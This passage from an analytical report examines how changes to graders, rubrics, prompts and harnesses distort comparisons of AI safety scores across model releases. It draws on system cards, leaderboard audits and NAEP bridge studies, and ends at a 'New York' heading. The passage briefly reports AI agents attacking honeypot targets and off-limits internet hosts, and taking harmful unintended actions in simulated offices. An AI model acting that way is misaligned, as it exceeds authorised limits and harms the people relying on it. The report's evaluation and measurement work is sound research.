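The announced banking fix turned no passes into fails, and all of the score changes came from the grading code. The fix reversed the order of 4 of the 136 pairs of entries on the 17-entry leaderboard.

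The new airline criteria changed the verdict on 77 of 800 conversations (9.6%). Some went from fail to pass and others from pass to fail. These changes partly cancelled out, so someone who saw only the totals would underestimate how much the standard had changed.

The re-grading command misread four telecom files because it identified a special type of run by the agent's name, and those files used a slightly different name. One score fell from 99% to 17%. Liu confirmed the cause with another file, which used the name the command recognised and kept its original score.

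Most people who had the old score would suspect the software after a fall of 82 points. The 13-point gap on HAL was more likely to mislead, because many readers would expect a general-purpose agent to do somewhat worse than a specialised one.

### A robot that never moved

*Rewarding Success as Risk*, the robot-safety audit of the VLA-Arena leaderboard, found a case in which a revision of the grading software reversed which model looked safer. The leaderboard uses simulated tasks to test models that control a robot from camera images and written instructions. The software adds 10 penalty points each time a safety check finds a problem, such as the gripper touching an obstacle or an object falling. Readers take a lower average penalty to mean a safer model.

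The audit tested the check for fallen objects by keeping the robot still, so any object flagged as fallen was a false alarm. It ran the older and newer versions of the evaluator on the untouched scene. The older version flagged teapots as fallen in 1,352 of 1,560 checks and objects in the static-obstacle tasks in all 1,950, but it never flagged a mug. The newer version flagged nothing in 5,720 checks.

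The older evaluator compared each object's position with a stored starting position that was wrong. For the teapots, the software saved a random orientation and then moved the scene to a fixed starting layout without updating the saved value. It also mixed up the order of the four numbers that describe an orientation, so a turn of about 11 degrees counted as a fall when the intended limit was about 29 degrees. For the static objects, the stored height was about 7 cm too high, and the evaluator treated a drop of more than 5 cm as a fall.

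The older evaluator also applied this penalty only when the robot completed its task, so a robot that always failed lost no points to it. On the first level of the moving-obstacle tasks, each success wrongly lost an average of 6.85 points.

The audit then took recorded runs by two models, π0 and SmolVLA, and scored the same movements with both versions.

| Model | Runs | Tasks completed | Average penalty, older evaluator | Average penalty, newer evaluator |
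|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 500 | 89.4% | 6.36 | 1.08 |
| SmolVLA | 600 | 36.0% | 3.92 | 15.30 |

SmolVLA looks safer than π0 under the older evaluator and far more dangerous under the newer one. Without the check for falls, the older evaluator would have given the two models about the same score. π0 looked worse under the older evaluator mainly because it completed more tasks.

The newer evaluator isn't necessarily right either, and the audit does not treat its ranking as valid. The evaluator adds a penalty for every step of contact with an obstacle, and it also penalizes falls when the robot fails its task, so a model that fails more often tends to get a higher penalty. On successful runs the two models had almost the same penalty, 0.385 and 0.356, and nearly all of the gap between them came from failed runs. Some of that gap reflects physical risk, because SmolVLA often moved or tipped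 the obstacles it touched. But the comparison covers only five tasks, and if those are treated as a sample of the tasks a robot might face, neither version of the evaluator shows a statistically significant difference between the models.

The published scores don't state which version of the evaluator produced them, so the audit looked for a numerical fingerprint. In another group of tasks, the older versions contained a check that was always true and added 10 points once per success. Any entry scored with those versions must satisfy:

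average penalty = 10 × success rate

For example, a model that completed 62% of those tasks would have a penalty of exactly 6.2. Of the 30 leaderboard entries, 26 fit the equation, which is consistent with their coming from an older version but doesn't prove it. The other four can't have come from an older version. This check doesn't require a robot, a model or access to the original runs. By the audit's estimate, false alarms made up about three quarters of a typical affected entry's penalty on the first level of the moving-obstacle tasks.

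These audits show how large an error can get but not how often labs make one. People are more likely to publish an audit that found a serious fault than one that found nothing. Public leaderboards also combine software from several teams and keep results from many versions in one column, whereas a lab can rerun its older models whenever it revises a test. But Liu could find HAL's faults because HAL releases its records, and a similar fault in a lab's private software could last much longer.

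### The same replies, a different grader

A grader's effect is easiest to isolate when the graded text stays fixed, as in the essay-marking study and *A Coin Flip for Safety*. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that a grader's accuracy depends on which model wrote the reply. Where that is true, replacing the grader can raise one model's score and lower another's.

The way a lab counts its results can matter as much as the verdicts. Liu cites *Rollout Cards*, which proposes a reporting standard for agent research. It found that rankings based on the same recorded runs could reverse when the reporting rule changed. None of the 50 code repositories it audited reported failed or skipped runs.

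In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, Anthropic changed its grader for single-turn requests (one user message and one reply) from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Opus 4.6. The old grader tended to give scores at the extremes of the scale, while the new one gives more in the middle and so catches moderate violations that the old one may have passed. Anthropic warned that older models' scores "may differ slightly" from those in earlier cards, but its table contains only the new grader's scores.

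Even a slight difference between graders could matter. Opus 4.8 gave harmless replies to 97.98% of the harmful requests, and its predecessor, Opus 4.7, to 97.43%. If a grader caught five or six more moderate violations per thousand replies from one of these models, that model's score would fall by about 0.55 points, the gap between the two. Anthropic graded both models with Opus 4.6, so the comparison in its table is sound.

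In Anthropic's multi-turn tests, a language model plays a user who tries to lead the tested model towards harm over a whole conversation. Anthropic switched both this simulated user and the grader from Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6, and recalibrated a few rubrics at the same time. It found the new simulated user more persuasive and the new grader slightly stricter. Both changes should lower scores, but readers can't tell from the published results how much each one contributed.

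### OpenAI's updated alignment tests

The clearest before-and-after figures from a lab come from the alignment tests that OpenAI updated in September 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate rose from 5% to 7.3% on the blocked-command test and from 55.4% to 59.6% on a second test.

The second test is a honeypot, a trap that tempts a model to break a rule. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a secret text. It hid another copy of the text in a nearby part of the test system that the model was not supposed to attack. The model should leave that part alone, even if it can't solve the problem.

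Chance could explain both increases. OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs in either test. In both, however, it reports an outcome that occurred in 0.3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, which implies at least 286 runs even if the outcome occurred only once. With 300 independent runs on each version, two identical tests would differ by 2.3 points or more on the first test about a quarter of the time, and by 4.2 points or more on the honeypot about three times in ten. For the increases to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, OpenAI would have needed roughly 840 runs per version for the first test and 1,070 for the honeypot.

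The model may also have changed. In August, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna but kept the July versions in Codex, its coding tool. The August card distinguishes the two versions by month, but the alignment results in the Astra card refer only to "GPT-5.6 Sol". If OpenAI used the July version for the first set of results and the August version for the second, part of the increase would come from the change in model.

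OpenAI gives a third figure in its launch post for Astra, where it reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in a test that sounds like the honeypot. The card's 55.4% is for the highest reasoning setting, so a different setting may account for the gap. But the post doesn't explain the difference, so readers can't tell whether all three figures measure the same thing.

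Astra never attacked the honeypot in either version, so it beat the older model on both, by 55 points before the update and 60 after. The wider gap makes the older model look worse, but it is poor evidence that the test was changed for that purpose, because Astra already had a perfect score. The shift matters more when models score closer together. On the updated blocked-command test, GPT-5.6 Luna failed 4.3% of the time, which is clearly better than Sol's 7.3% on the same version but only slightly better than Sol's 5% on the old one.

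Scores can be much steadier on larger tests. OpenAI also replays tasks from its employees' coding work and counts how often a model misbehaves. When OpenAI went from using 54,218 tasks to 50,319, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of low-severity flags rose from 19.46% to 19.67%, and its rate of serious flags fell from 0.135% to 0.131%.

### Instructions and wording

Changing a model's instructions can affect its score far more than OpenAI's updates did. In one set of tests, OpenAI's models work in simulated offices with access to email, web browsers and sales software. OpenAI ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask the user for approval. The table gives the share of runs in which the model did something harmful that the user hadn't intended.

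| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Astra's lead shrinks from 15.4 points to 5.0. Both comparisons are useful, since the first measures the model alone and the second is closer to what customers get. But if a lab had published only the first comparison for one release and only the second for the next, GPT-5.6 Sol's harmful outcomes would seem to have fallen by more than half, even though the model hadn't changed.

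The wording of a single task can matter even more. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the institute ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked them in 2 of 500, or 0.4%. Switching a safety test from the first wording to the second would therefore cut the measured rate of attacks thirtyfold, with no change in the model. The first wording tests whether Astra recognises a limit that nobody has spelled out, while the second tests whether it obeys a stated one.

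Standing instructions can also change which model scores higher. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that, without the consumer app's instructions, the model replied harmlessly to 96.65% of harmful requests, about one percentage point below the older Sonnet 4.6. With those instructions, Sonnet 5 scored 99.20% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 98.29%. Both differences are well outside the margins of error. Anthropic attributes Sonnet 5's lower score mainly to questions about illegal drugs, where it sometimes gave specific doses, and found that the app's instructions largely corrected this.

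### The same Claude models in successive system cards

Readers can follow one measure over several releases in Anthropic's cards. The table gives the share of harmful single-turn requests that each model, running without the consumer app's instructions, answered harmlessly. A dash means the card's table leaves the model out.

| Model | Opus 4.8 card | Fable 5 card | Sonnet 5 card | Opus 5 card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
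| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.18% | 97.71% | 97.71% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.43% | – | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 97.23% | 95.86% | 95.86% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.98% | 97.46% | 97.46% | 97.46% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 97.09% | 97.09% | 97.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 96.94% | 96.94% | 96.94% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | – | 96.65% | 96.65% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | – | 96.34% |

The scores moved once, between the Opus 4.8 card of May 2026 and the Fable 5 card of June. Sonnet 4.6's score fell by 0.47 points, Opus 4.8's by 0.52 and Mythos Preview's by 1.37. Opus 4.8's drop is almost as large as its 0.55-point lead over Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had in May described as an improvement.

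Anthropic gives two reasons for changes in the June card. It had rewritten its prompts about violence to focus less on requests to justify violence and more on requests for help planning an attack, such as choosing weapons or avoiding detection. Also, from June, its scores for the Mythos and Fable models covered only runs with extended reasoning, whereas in May each score was an average of runs with and without it.

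The reporting change probably explains most of Mythos Preview's larger fall. If the new violence prompts lowered its score by the same half point as the other two models, about 0.9 points of its fall remain unexplained by the prompts. Its margin of error also grew from 0.14 to 0.24 points, about what we would expect if half the replies had dropped out and the failure rate had risen as reported. Mythos Preview may also have handled the new prompts worse than the others did, and we can't rule that out from the overall scores.

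Anthropic retested Mythos Preview on the June test, and its most capable model, Mythos 5, scored 1.23 points higher. A reader comparing scores from different cards would have missed this gain in safety. Mythos 5 scored 97.09% in June, slightly below the 97.23% that Mythos Preview had received in May, so the reader could have concluded that safety had not improved or had even slipped slightly.

After June, the older models' scores stop changing. Every score that appears in both the Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 cards matches to the hundredth of a point, as does every score that appears in both the Sonnet 5 card and Anthropic's card for Opus 5. A fresh run would almost never reproduce so many scores exactly, so Anthropic probably reused its stored results. Reusing results is a fair way to compare models as long as the prompts, grader and settings have not changed.

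The Fable 5.1 card repeats Opus 5's published score of 96.34%. Fable 5.1's own score differs from that by 1.67 points, more than three times the half-point shift in Sonnet 4.6's and Opus 4.8's scores in June. But if Anthropic revised the prompts or the grader and carried over the old Opus 5 result, some of the gap could come from the change in the test.

Anthropic's notes don't settle that question. The same sentence about "routine evaluation updates" appears under the tables in all of these cards, including those where none of the older scores changed. The sentence does apply to some other results, such as the tables on refusals of harmless requests, where Opus 4.8's rate in the consumer app rose from 0.49% to 0.55% between the Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 cards.

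Anthropic was more specific about two other changes in the Sonnet 5 card. It altered the software that grades political even-handedness, which slightly changed older models' scores, and left Fable 5 out of the chart because it had not retested that model. It also substantially revised its test conversations about tracking and surveillance. It marked Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as "n/a" on that test because it had withdrawn both models after a US government export-control directive and so did not run the new test on them. In both cases, Anthropic left a gap in the chart rather than show a score from the old version.

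The shifts are much larger in small tests. On multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, without the app's instructions, Mythos Preview behaved appropriately in 54% of conversations in the Opus 4.8 card and 70% in the Sonnet 5 card. Opus 4.8 rose from 58% to 61% and Sonnet 4.6 from 70% to 74%. Mythos Preview's margins of error were 14 and 13 points, which suggests each score came from only about 50 conversations. Chance could account for its whole 16-point rise, and the change in reporting may have contributed. In the same table of the Sonnet 5 card, Sonnet 5 scored 11 points below Sonnet 4.6, a difference Anthropic describes as not statistically significant.

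## How can a test change without breaking the comparison?

A lab can separate a change in its model from a change in its test by running the old and new models on both versions of the test. The invented lab from the stalking example replaced its rubric with one that passes partial answers. It could also grade its previous chatbot under the new rubric.

| | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Old chatbot | 93.0% | 95.0% |
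| New chatbot | 96.0% | 97.5% |

If the lab set the new chatbot's 97.5% beside the published 93.0%, readers would see a gain of 4.5 points. This naive difference has two parts:

naive difference = model effect + instrument effect

97.5 − 93.0 = (97.5 − 95.0) + (95.0 − 93.0) = 2.5 + 2.0

The model effect is the difference between the two chatbots' scores under one rubric, and the instrument effect is the difference between one chatbot's scores under the two rubrics. Here the change of rubric produced nearly half of the apparent gain.

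### Reruns and bridge studies

A baseline rerun supplies the 95.0% in the table. It gives readers a fair comparison under the new rubric, and anyone who still has the published 93.0% can work out the instrument effect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes such a rerun. The company had replaced its jailbreak benchmark with harder, multi-turn conversations, so it also ran two older models on the new test. It found a large improvement from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 and a smaller one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. But it gave no score for GPT-5.4 on the old benchmark, so the old series stops one model earlier.

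A bridge study on the new chatbot gives its score under the old rubric, 96.0%. That score is useful even if the lab is about to drop the old rubric, because it adds one last fair comparison to the old series. The lab can also use it to check whether the new rubric changed both chatbots' scores equally.

Schools have dealt with this problem for decades. *Measuring Change in a Changing World* (Ho, 2022) describes three grades of bridge study, which link an old test to a new one, for the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests national samples of US students. In a bronze study, testers put some old questions into the new test. In a silver study, they give both tests in the second year. In a gold study, they give both tests in both years, which shows whether the gap between the tests is changing. If a silver study fails to link the tests, the old test still provides a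 valid trend up to the second year.

School testers have to plan a comparison of old and new tests in advance, because they can't go back two years to give a new test to that year's nine-year-olds. An AI lab can decide to make the comparison later, as long as it can still run the old model. In August 2025, OpenAI published results for both older and newer models on both its old and new sets of forbidden requests.

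Rerunning a test on the older model can also help when the method isn't changing, because any bias that affects both models equally cancels out. In its forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI simulated replies from both that model and GPT-5.5 and compared the two simulations, instead of comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's simulated replies with GPT-5.5's actual record.

### When a change affects the models differently

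In the table, the new rubric adds 2.0 points to the old chatbot's score and 1.5 to the new one's. The model effect is therefore 3.0 points under the old rubric and 2.5 under the new. Statisticians call this difference an interaction. This one is small enough to have little effect on the comparison, and the lab can report a gain of between 2.5 and 3.0 points.

Some interactions appear only because of the choice of scale. Suppose one grader catches 70% of unsafe replies, its replacement catches 90%, and neither raises false alarms. If 10% of the old model's replies and 5% of the new model's are unsafe, the change of grader raises the old model's reported rate from 7% to 9% and the new model's from 3.5% to 4.5%. The old model's rate rises by 2 percentage points and the new model's by 1, but both rise by the same 29%, and the new model's rate is half the old model's under either grader. A lab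 should therefore look at ratios as well as percentage points.

Some test changes affect models differently on any reasonable scale. For example, OpenAI's confirmation policy for simulated office work cut GPT-5.6 Sol's harmful outcomes by 10.8 points and GPT-6 Astra's by 0.4. The lab can't correct for such a change by subtracting the same amount from every model's score, so it can only publish the comparison under each condition.

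Labs often make several changes at once, in which case the four cells show only the combined effect. If a lab replaces its prompts, grader and harness together, it can rerun the old model with the changes added one at a time. This takes three runs instead of one and shows roughly how much each change contributed, although the results can depend on the order in which the changes are added. Ho suggests staggering major changes and giving each its own bridge study.

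### Scoring old outputs again

If only the grader or rubric has changed, the lab can re-grade the stored outputs instead of running the models again. This takes little compute and avoids the random variation between runs. If the lab removes prompts, it can recalculate the old score without them. It does need a new run if it adds prompts.

Re-grading stored conversations can't show how a model would have behaved under a different harness. When Anthropic replaced both the simulated user and the grader in its multi-turn tests, the stored conversations contained replies to the old simulated user. Anthropic could have re-graded them to measure the grader's effect, but not to learn how the models would have responded to a more persuasive user. The same problem arises with a new time limit, new tools or an attacker that adapts to each reply.

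Incomplete logs are another obstacle. A rubric that covers a model's actions as well as its words needs a record of every tool call and its result. If the lab kept only the final messages, the new grader will pass harmful actions that are missing from the record. Even complete logs can produce wrong scores if the software misreads them, as happened with the τ²-bench files, whose scores dropped by up to 82 points.

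Once a lab can no longer run an old model, it can still score the model's stored outputs with a new rubric, but it can't test the model on new prompts. Outsiders usually lose access first, because a lab can keep a private copy of a model it has withdrawn from sale. If the old grader was a commercial model that its provider has withdrawn, nobody can score the new model's outputs by the old standard, and the lower-left cell of the table stays empty. A lab can avoid this by running the old grader on the new model's outputs before switching graders.

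### When the older model has changed as well

OpenAI compares each new model with the latest version of its predecessors. Suppose an old model scored 97% at launch, an update lowered that to 95%, and the new model scores 96%, all on the same test. OpenAI's method shows a gain of one point, which is the right figure for a customer choosing between the two today. But anyone asking whether each launch is safer than the last would want a comparison with the old model's launch score, which shows a loss of one point.

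Both the HealthBench medical test and the older models' results on it changed within four months. The table gives raw scores and the average answer length in characters.

| Model | March 2026 card | July 2026 card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63.3 (2,676) | 60.7 (2,645) |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.6 (3,311) | 55.7 (2,275) |

OpenAI had announced an updated implementation of HealthBench in May, which may explain why GPT-5.2's score fell 2.6 points while its answers stayed almost the same length. GPT-5.4's score fell 6.9 points, and its answers became 31% shorter. Changing the grader can't shorten a model's answers, so OpenAI must have run a different version of GPT-5.4 or used different settings.

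The shorter answers probably account for most of GPT-5.4's fall. If we apply OpenAI's length penalty to the March scores, GPT-5.4 gets 54.8, close to its adjusted July score of 54.0. GPT-5.2 gets 59.3, compared with 56.8 in July. This is a rough check, since the penalty may not suit the earlier implementation. GPT-5.2's lead over GPT-5.4 grew from 0.7 points in March to 5.0 in July, but the published figures don't show how much of that change came from the models.

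OpenAI could fix this by adding a column for the version it tested at launch. The naive difference would then have three parts: the update to the old model, the change in the test, and the change from the old model to the new one.

### Paired tests

A lab that finds a difference between two models also has to check whether it could be due to chance. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI used an exact McNemar test to compare two models on the same prompts. The test ignores every prompt on which both models passed or both failed. On the remaining prompts only one model failed, and if the models are equally safe, each should account for about half of those failures. The p-value is the probability that equally safe models would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

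From GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant, the score for hate fell by 7.7 points and the score for sexual content fell by 5.1 points, but only the smaller drop was statistically significant. Significance depends on the size of the change, the number of prompts, and how often the two models' verdicts differ.

OpenAI's extremism scores show how little a non-significant result can mean. OpenAI's table omits the number of prompts, but the four models' scores (1.000, 0.981, 1.000 and 0.943) fit a set of 53 prompts with 0, 1, 0 and 3 failures. This assumes one reply per prompt and the usual 5% significance level. With twice as many prompts, GPT-5.5 Instant would have failed six, and OpenAI would have marked the drop as significant. Three failures against none gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)³, or 0.25, and even five against none gives 0.0625. So on a set this small, a model could go from never failing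 to failing 9% of the time without a significant result.

The same test works for two graders that score the same outputs. Suppose the old grader flags 5% of outputs and the new one flags 3%. Both flag 2%, only the old one flags another 3%, and only the new one flags another 1%. Let b be the share that only the old grader flags, and c the share that only the new one flags. The number of outputs needed is approximately:

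n = [1.96 × √(b + c) + 0.84 × √(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of this size. With b at 0.03 and c at 0.01, n is about 780 outputs. The graders would disagree on about 31 of those outputs, with about 23 flagged only by the old grader and 8 only by the new one.

If each grader scored a separate sample, the lab would need about 1,500 outputs per grader, or 3,000 in all. Separate samples need to be larger because one grader may happen to get more of the bad outputs. When both graders score the same outputs, the lab needs fewer outputs the more the graders agree. If the new grader never flagged anything the old one passed, about 390 outputs would be enough. If the two graders' verdicts were unrelated, the lab would need about 1,500, each scored by both graders.

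Detecting a shift takes far fewer outputs than measuring it precisely. With 780 outputs, the lab's estimate would be 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 3.4. That interval is too wide to correct a comparison between models half a point apart. Narrowing it to half a point on either side would take about 6,100 outputs. If a lab finds no significant difference between its graders, it should report how large a shift it could have missed.

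### The reading scores of 1986

The 1986 NAEP reading results are an example of what happens when a cell is missing. Scores for 9- and 17-year-olds had fallen so steeply since 1984 that NAEP's director, Archie Lapointe, called the data "unbelievable", according to Rothman's *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (1988). The 13-year-olds' scores looked normal, and other reading tests showed no similar decline. Staff held back the results and even considered whether the space shuttle Challenger's explosion, which happened on a day of testing, had upset the students.

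NAEP had changed many things at once. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) lists a new definition of age eligibility and a single spring testing period instead of three during the year. A panel of 15 experts later blamed the decline on the test's design and administration. The panel noted that students had taken the test 22 days earlier in the year than in 1984 and had answered more background questions, and it suggested that the 1984 scores had been unusually high (Rothman, 1988, *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*). One member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, dissented. She thought the decline was real and suggested that a shift away from phonics had hurt weaker readers.

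Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling and scaling but wrote that the effect of the other changes "cannot be estimated from existing data". NAEP had results only for the 1984 students on the 1984 test and the 1986 students on the 1986 test.

So in 1988 NAEP gave both versions to samples of that year's students. From the results, Zwick, Beaton and colleagues concluded in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990) that reading had declined only slightly from 1984 to 1986 and had recovered by 1988, as Rothman reported in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (1990). Chall was partly right, since the small decline was real. The most likely cause of the steep fall in the 1986 scores was that NAEP had asked the 1984 questions in a different context. That explanation was still incomplete, and NAEP again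 left the 1986 scores out of its published trend.

The report's advice was "When measuring change, do not change the measure." For an AI lab, the 1986 case is a warning that changing the harness in particular can break the comparison, even when every prompt stays the same.

The bridge study measured the effect of the changes on students in 1988, so NAEP also had to assume that the effect was the same in 1986. In *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, Kolen makes this point about a similar plan to link two NAEP tests, and says that only repeating the study in other years could check the assumption. An AI lab would likewise need to measure the instrument effect on more than one model.

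OpenAI tests whether a second model can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. GPT-5.4 unexpectedly did substantially worse than GPT-5 on two groups of tasks. Staff read the failures and concluded that mismatched or unreliable grading probably caused much of the drop. OpenAI published the results with this explanation and said it would leave the two weakest tests out of future system cards until it had repaired them.

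That is more open than withholding the scores, and the explanation is plausible. But reading the failures afterwards is weaker evidence than a bridge study, and OpenAI says it can't fully rule out other causes for one of the two tests. It could get better evidence by running both GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 on the repaired tests. It would also help to know whether staff examine surprising improvements as closely as these failures.

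### Linking through shared prompts

A lab that can't rerun an old model can still estimate how that model would have done on a new test, if the two tests share some prompts. Suppose the old model passed 90% of the shared prompts, and the new model passes 95% of them and 92% of the new prompts. On the shared prompts, the old model's odds of passing were 9 to 1 and the new model's are 19 to 1, which is 2.11 times as high. The new model's odds on the new prompts are 11.5 to 1. Dividing by 2.11 gives the old model odds of about 5.4 to 1 on those prompts, or a pass rate of 84.5%.

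This is a simple version of what educational testers call linking. It assumes the new model's advantage is the same on both groups of prompts. Kolen reserves "equating" for the strictest kind of link, between tests that measure the same thing in the same way. The shared questions must represent the whole test and appear in the same context each time.

In *Review of the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) Test Design*, Mazzeo and von Davier recommend similar caution for PISA, an international school test. They advise repeating whole blocks of questions and report that, since the 1986 episode, NAEP has assumed any change might matter unless there is evidence otherwise. An AI lab would follow the same advice by keeping complete scenarios, with their instructions and tools, and by choosing shared prompts from every category of harm.

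NAEP's 2004 bridge study shows how to check the link between two versions of a test. NAEP had replaced outdated questions, removed "I don't know" as an answer and begun to provide accommodations for students with disabilities and those still learning English. It randomly assigned students to the old or new version. According to NAEP's *Comparison of Bridge and Modified Assessments*, staff first excluded the students who received accommodations and set the two average scores equal. When they added those students back, nine-year-olds averaged 216 in reading on the new version and 219 on the old. Because the averages had already been made equal, this gap reflects a difference in who took the test rather than in how hard it was.

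For the same reason, matching averages couldn't show that the link worked. The useful evidence was that scores also matched for nearly every group of students, such as girls or students in a given region. For a safety test, the equivalent check is whether a link based on total scores also holds for each category of harm and across model families.

### When linking fails

Saturation leaves too few failures to compare. Suppose the old model fails 2 of 300 shared prompts and the new model fails 1. The new model's odds of passing are about twice the old model's, so if the new model passes 92% of the new prompts, the link puts the old model at 85%. Had the old model failed one prompt fewer, the link would have put it at 92%, and the lab would report no gain instead of a gain of seven points. Saturation can also occur well below 100%. OpenAI believes HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling"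 for the best models, although their scores are only in the fifties.

Leaked prompts bias the link in favour of the newer model, which is more likely to have trained on them. In the earlier example, suppose the new model would have passed 92% of the shared prompts if none had leaked. The link would then give the old model an estimated pass rate of 90% on the new prompts, and the estimated gain would be 2 points. With the leak, the estimated gain is 7.5 points. Stedman (2009) notes in *The NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessment* that students in the 1970s scored higher on questions NAEP had released to the public.

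AI labs can have this problem without any leak. OpenAI says that both prompt-injection tests in the GPT-5.4 card came from the same data it used for training, so they don't show how the model handles new kinds of attack. Using those prompts to link the old and new versions of a test could therefore overstate how well the model resists such attacks.

A shared prompt can also become easier while its wording stays the same. Kolen describes a NAEP science question about acid rain that students answered better over the years, probably because acid rain was in the news. A prompt about a famous cyberattack could likewise become easier as more accounts of the attack enter the training data.

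When a lab changes its definition of harm, the old and new scores measure different things. If partial help now counts as harmful, for example, the new score can't be calculated from the old one, because the old verdicts don't show which replies marked safe gave partial help. The lab can get both scores by re-grading, but it should publish them as two measures. *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) points out that starting a new trend can reveal progress that an outdated definition would hide.

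Ho is more willing to continue a trend across such changes, and compares this to the consumer price index. Statisticians replaced the rotary phone in the index with the mobile phone. They don't need to know what a rotary phone would cost today, because prices only have to be comparable over the last few years. On this view, a lab could replace its prompts gradually and claim only that recent models are comparable.

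That works for showing a trend but is risky for a threshold. Ho can accept some drift in what a score means because NAEP has no consequences for individual students. A safety threshold can determine whether a lab must add safeguards, so 95% has to mean the same thing from one release to the next. Errors also build up when links are chained. If each link is uncertain by about 1.4 points either way, as in the 780-output example, four independent links together are uncertain by about 2.8 points.

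### The cost of overlap

Bridge studies take time and money. NAEP gave the old version of its test to about 28,000 students in 2004 just to continue its trends. After the 1986 episode, NAEP's contract required field trials of any new design, and Lapointe admitted that this "slows down the pace of change". Kolen adds that running two tests side by side can confuse readers, who see two sets of scores for the same subject.

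AI labs release models much faster. OpenAI published system cards on March 5, May 4, July 9 and September 3, 2026, about two months apart. A bridge study that delayed a release by three weeks would use up about a third of the time between releases.

But the short release cycle also makes it easier to run old and new tests together for a while. Zwick and colleagues recommended that NAEP wait until new questions had appeared in two consecutive assessments before using them to measure long-term trends. That took NAEP two years, but it would take OpenAI about two months. OpenAI could report both tests in one system card and rely on the new one in the next.

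The cost also depends on the kind of test. Scoring 780 stored replies with two graders takes 1,560 short calls to a language model, a trivial expense for a large lab. Rerunning agents costs more. Anthropic roughly quadrupled its work on rewind-attacker by testing three older models as well as the new one. Tests that need human experts cost the most, and the same experts may not be available a year later.

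A lab with little time could re-grade stored outputs after every change of grader or rubric, and do full reruns before release only for major redesigns and for tests that affect decisions about safeguards. It could do the other reruns after release, provided it has kept the old model, the old grader and complete logs. If a new test reveals a serious danger, the lab should act on the result immediately and do the bridge study linking the old and new tests later.

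## What must labs disclose about changes, and whom do they let check?

Rules in California, New York and the European Union require a lab that rewrites its safety framework to publish or report the change. They don't require a lab to run a bridge study or to warn readers that two scores aren't comparable, and they cover a new grader, rubric or dataset filter only indirectly.

### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It follows a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies can check their claims (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, 2026).

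*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the law had applied in April 2025, OpenAI might have had to publicly justify narrowing its promise to test fine-tuned models.

SB 53 requires a transparency report with each new frontier model. In it, the developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and describe how third parties were involved. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that a system card can serve as this report. The summary can leave out which grader was used, and the law doesn't require the developer to explain how its test methods differ from those used for the previous model. A developer could probably comply with a system card that attributed every changed score to "routine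 evaluation updates".

The report also covers only catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That definition covers tests of biological and cyber capability, but not the stalking test or most tests of hate speech, self-harm or social bias. A lab could rewrite the rubrics for all the excluded tests between releases without changing anything SB 53 covers.

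Two other parts of the law might apply when a lab changes a grader. The first requires the developer's framework to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds. If a lab names a grader or a cut-off score in its framework, replacing it could count as a material modification. But OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves its indicative thresholds to other documents, and a lab that does this can change them without modifying the framework. The law therefore constrains labs more when their frameworks are specific.

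The second is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A lab might break the ban if it loosened the rubric of a bioweapons test, saw the score improve on stored replies, and then announced that its new model was safer. But the law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A lab that never measured the effect of its new rubric may find it easier to claim good faith than one that did, so the exception may discourage labs from measuring it.

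Only the state's Attorney General can sue to enforce SB 53, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Lawmakers had cut this from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). Those summaries are confidential. SB 53 gives no agency a specific right to see stored outputs or a grader's instructions, so the Attorney General would have to obtain them through an ordinary investigation or a lawsuit.

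An earlier draft of California's law would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly. The audits would have checked only whether developers followed their own safety protocols, so an auditor would have had grounds to object to a new grader only if the protocol restricted such changes.

### New York

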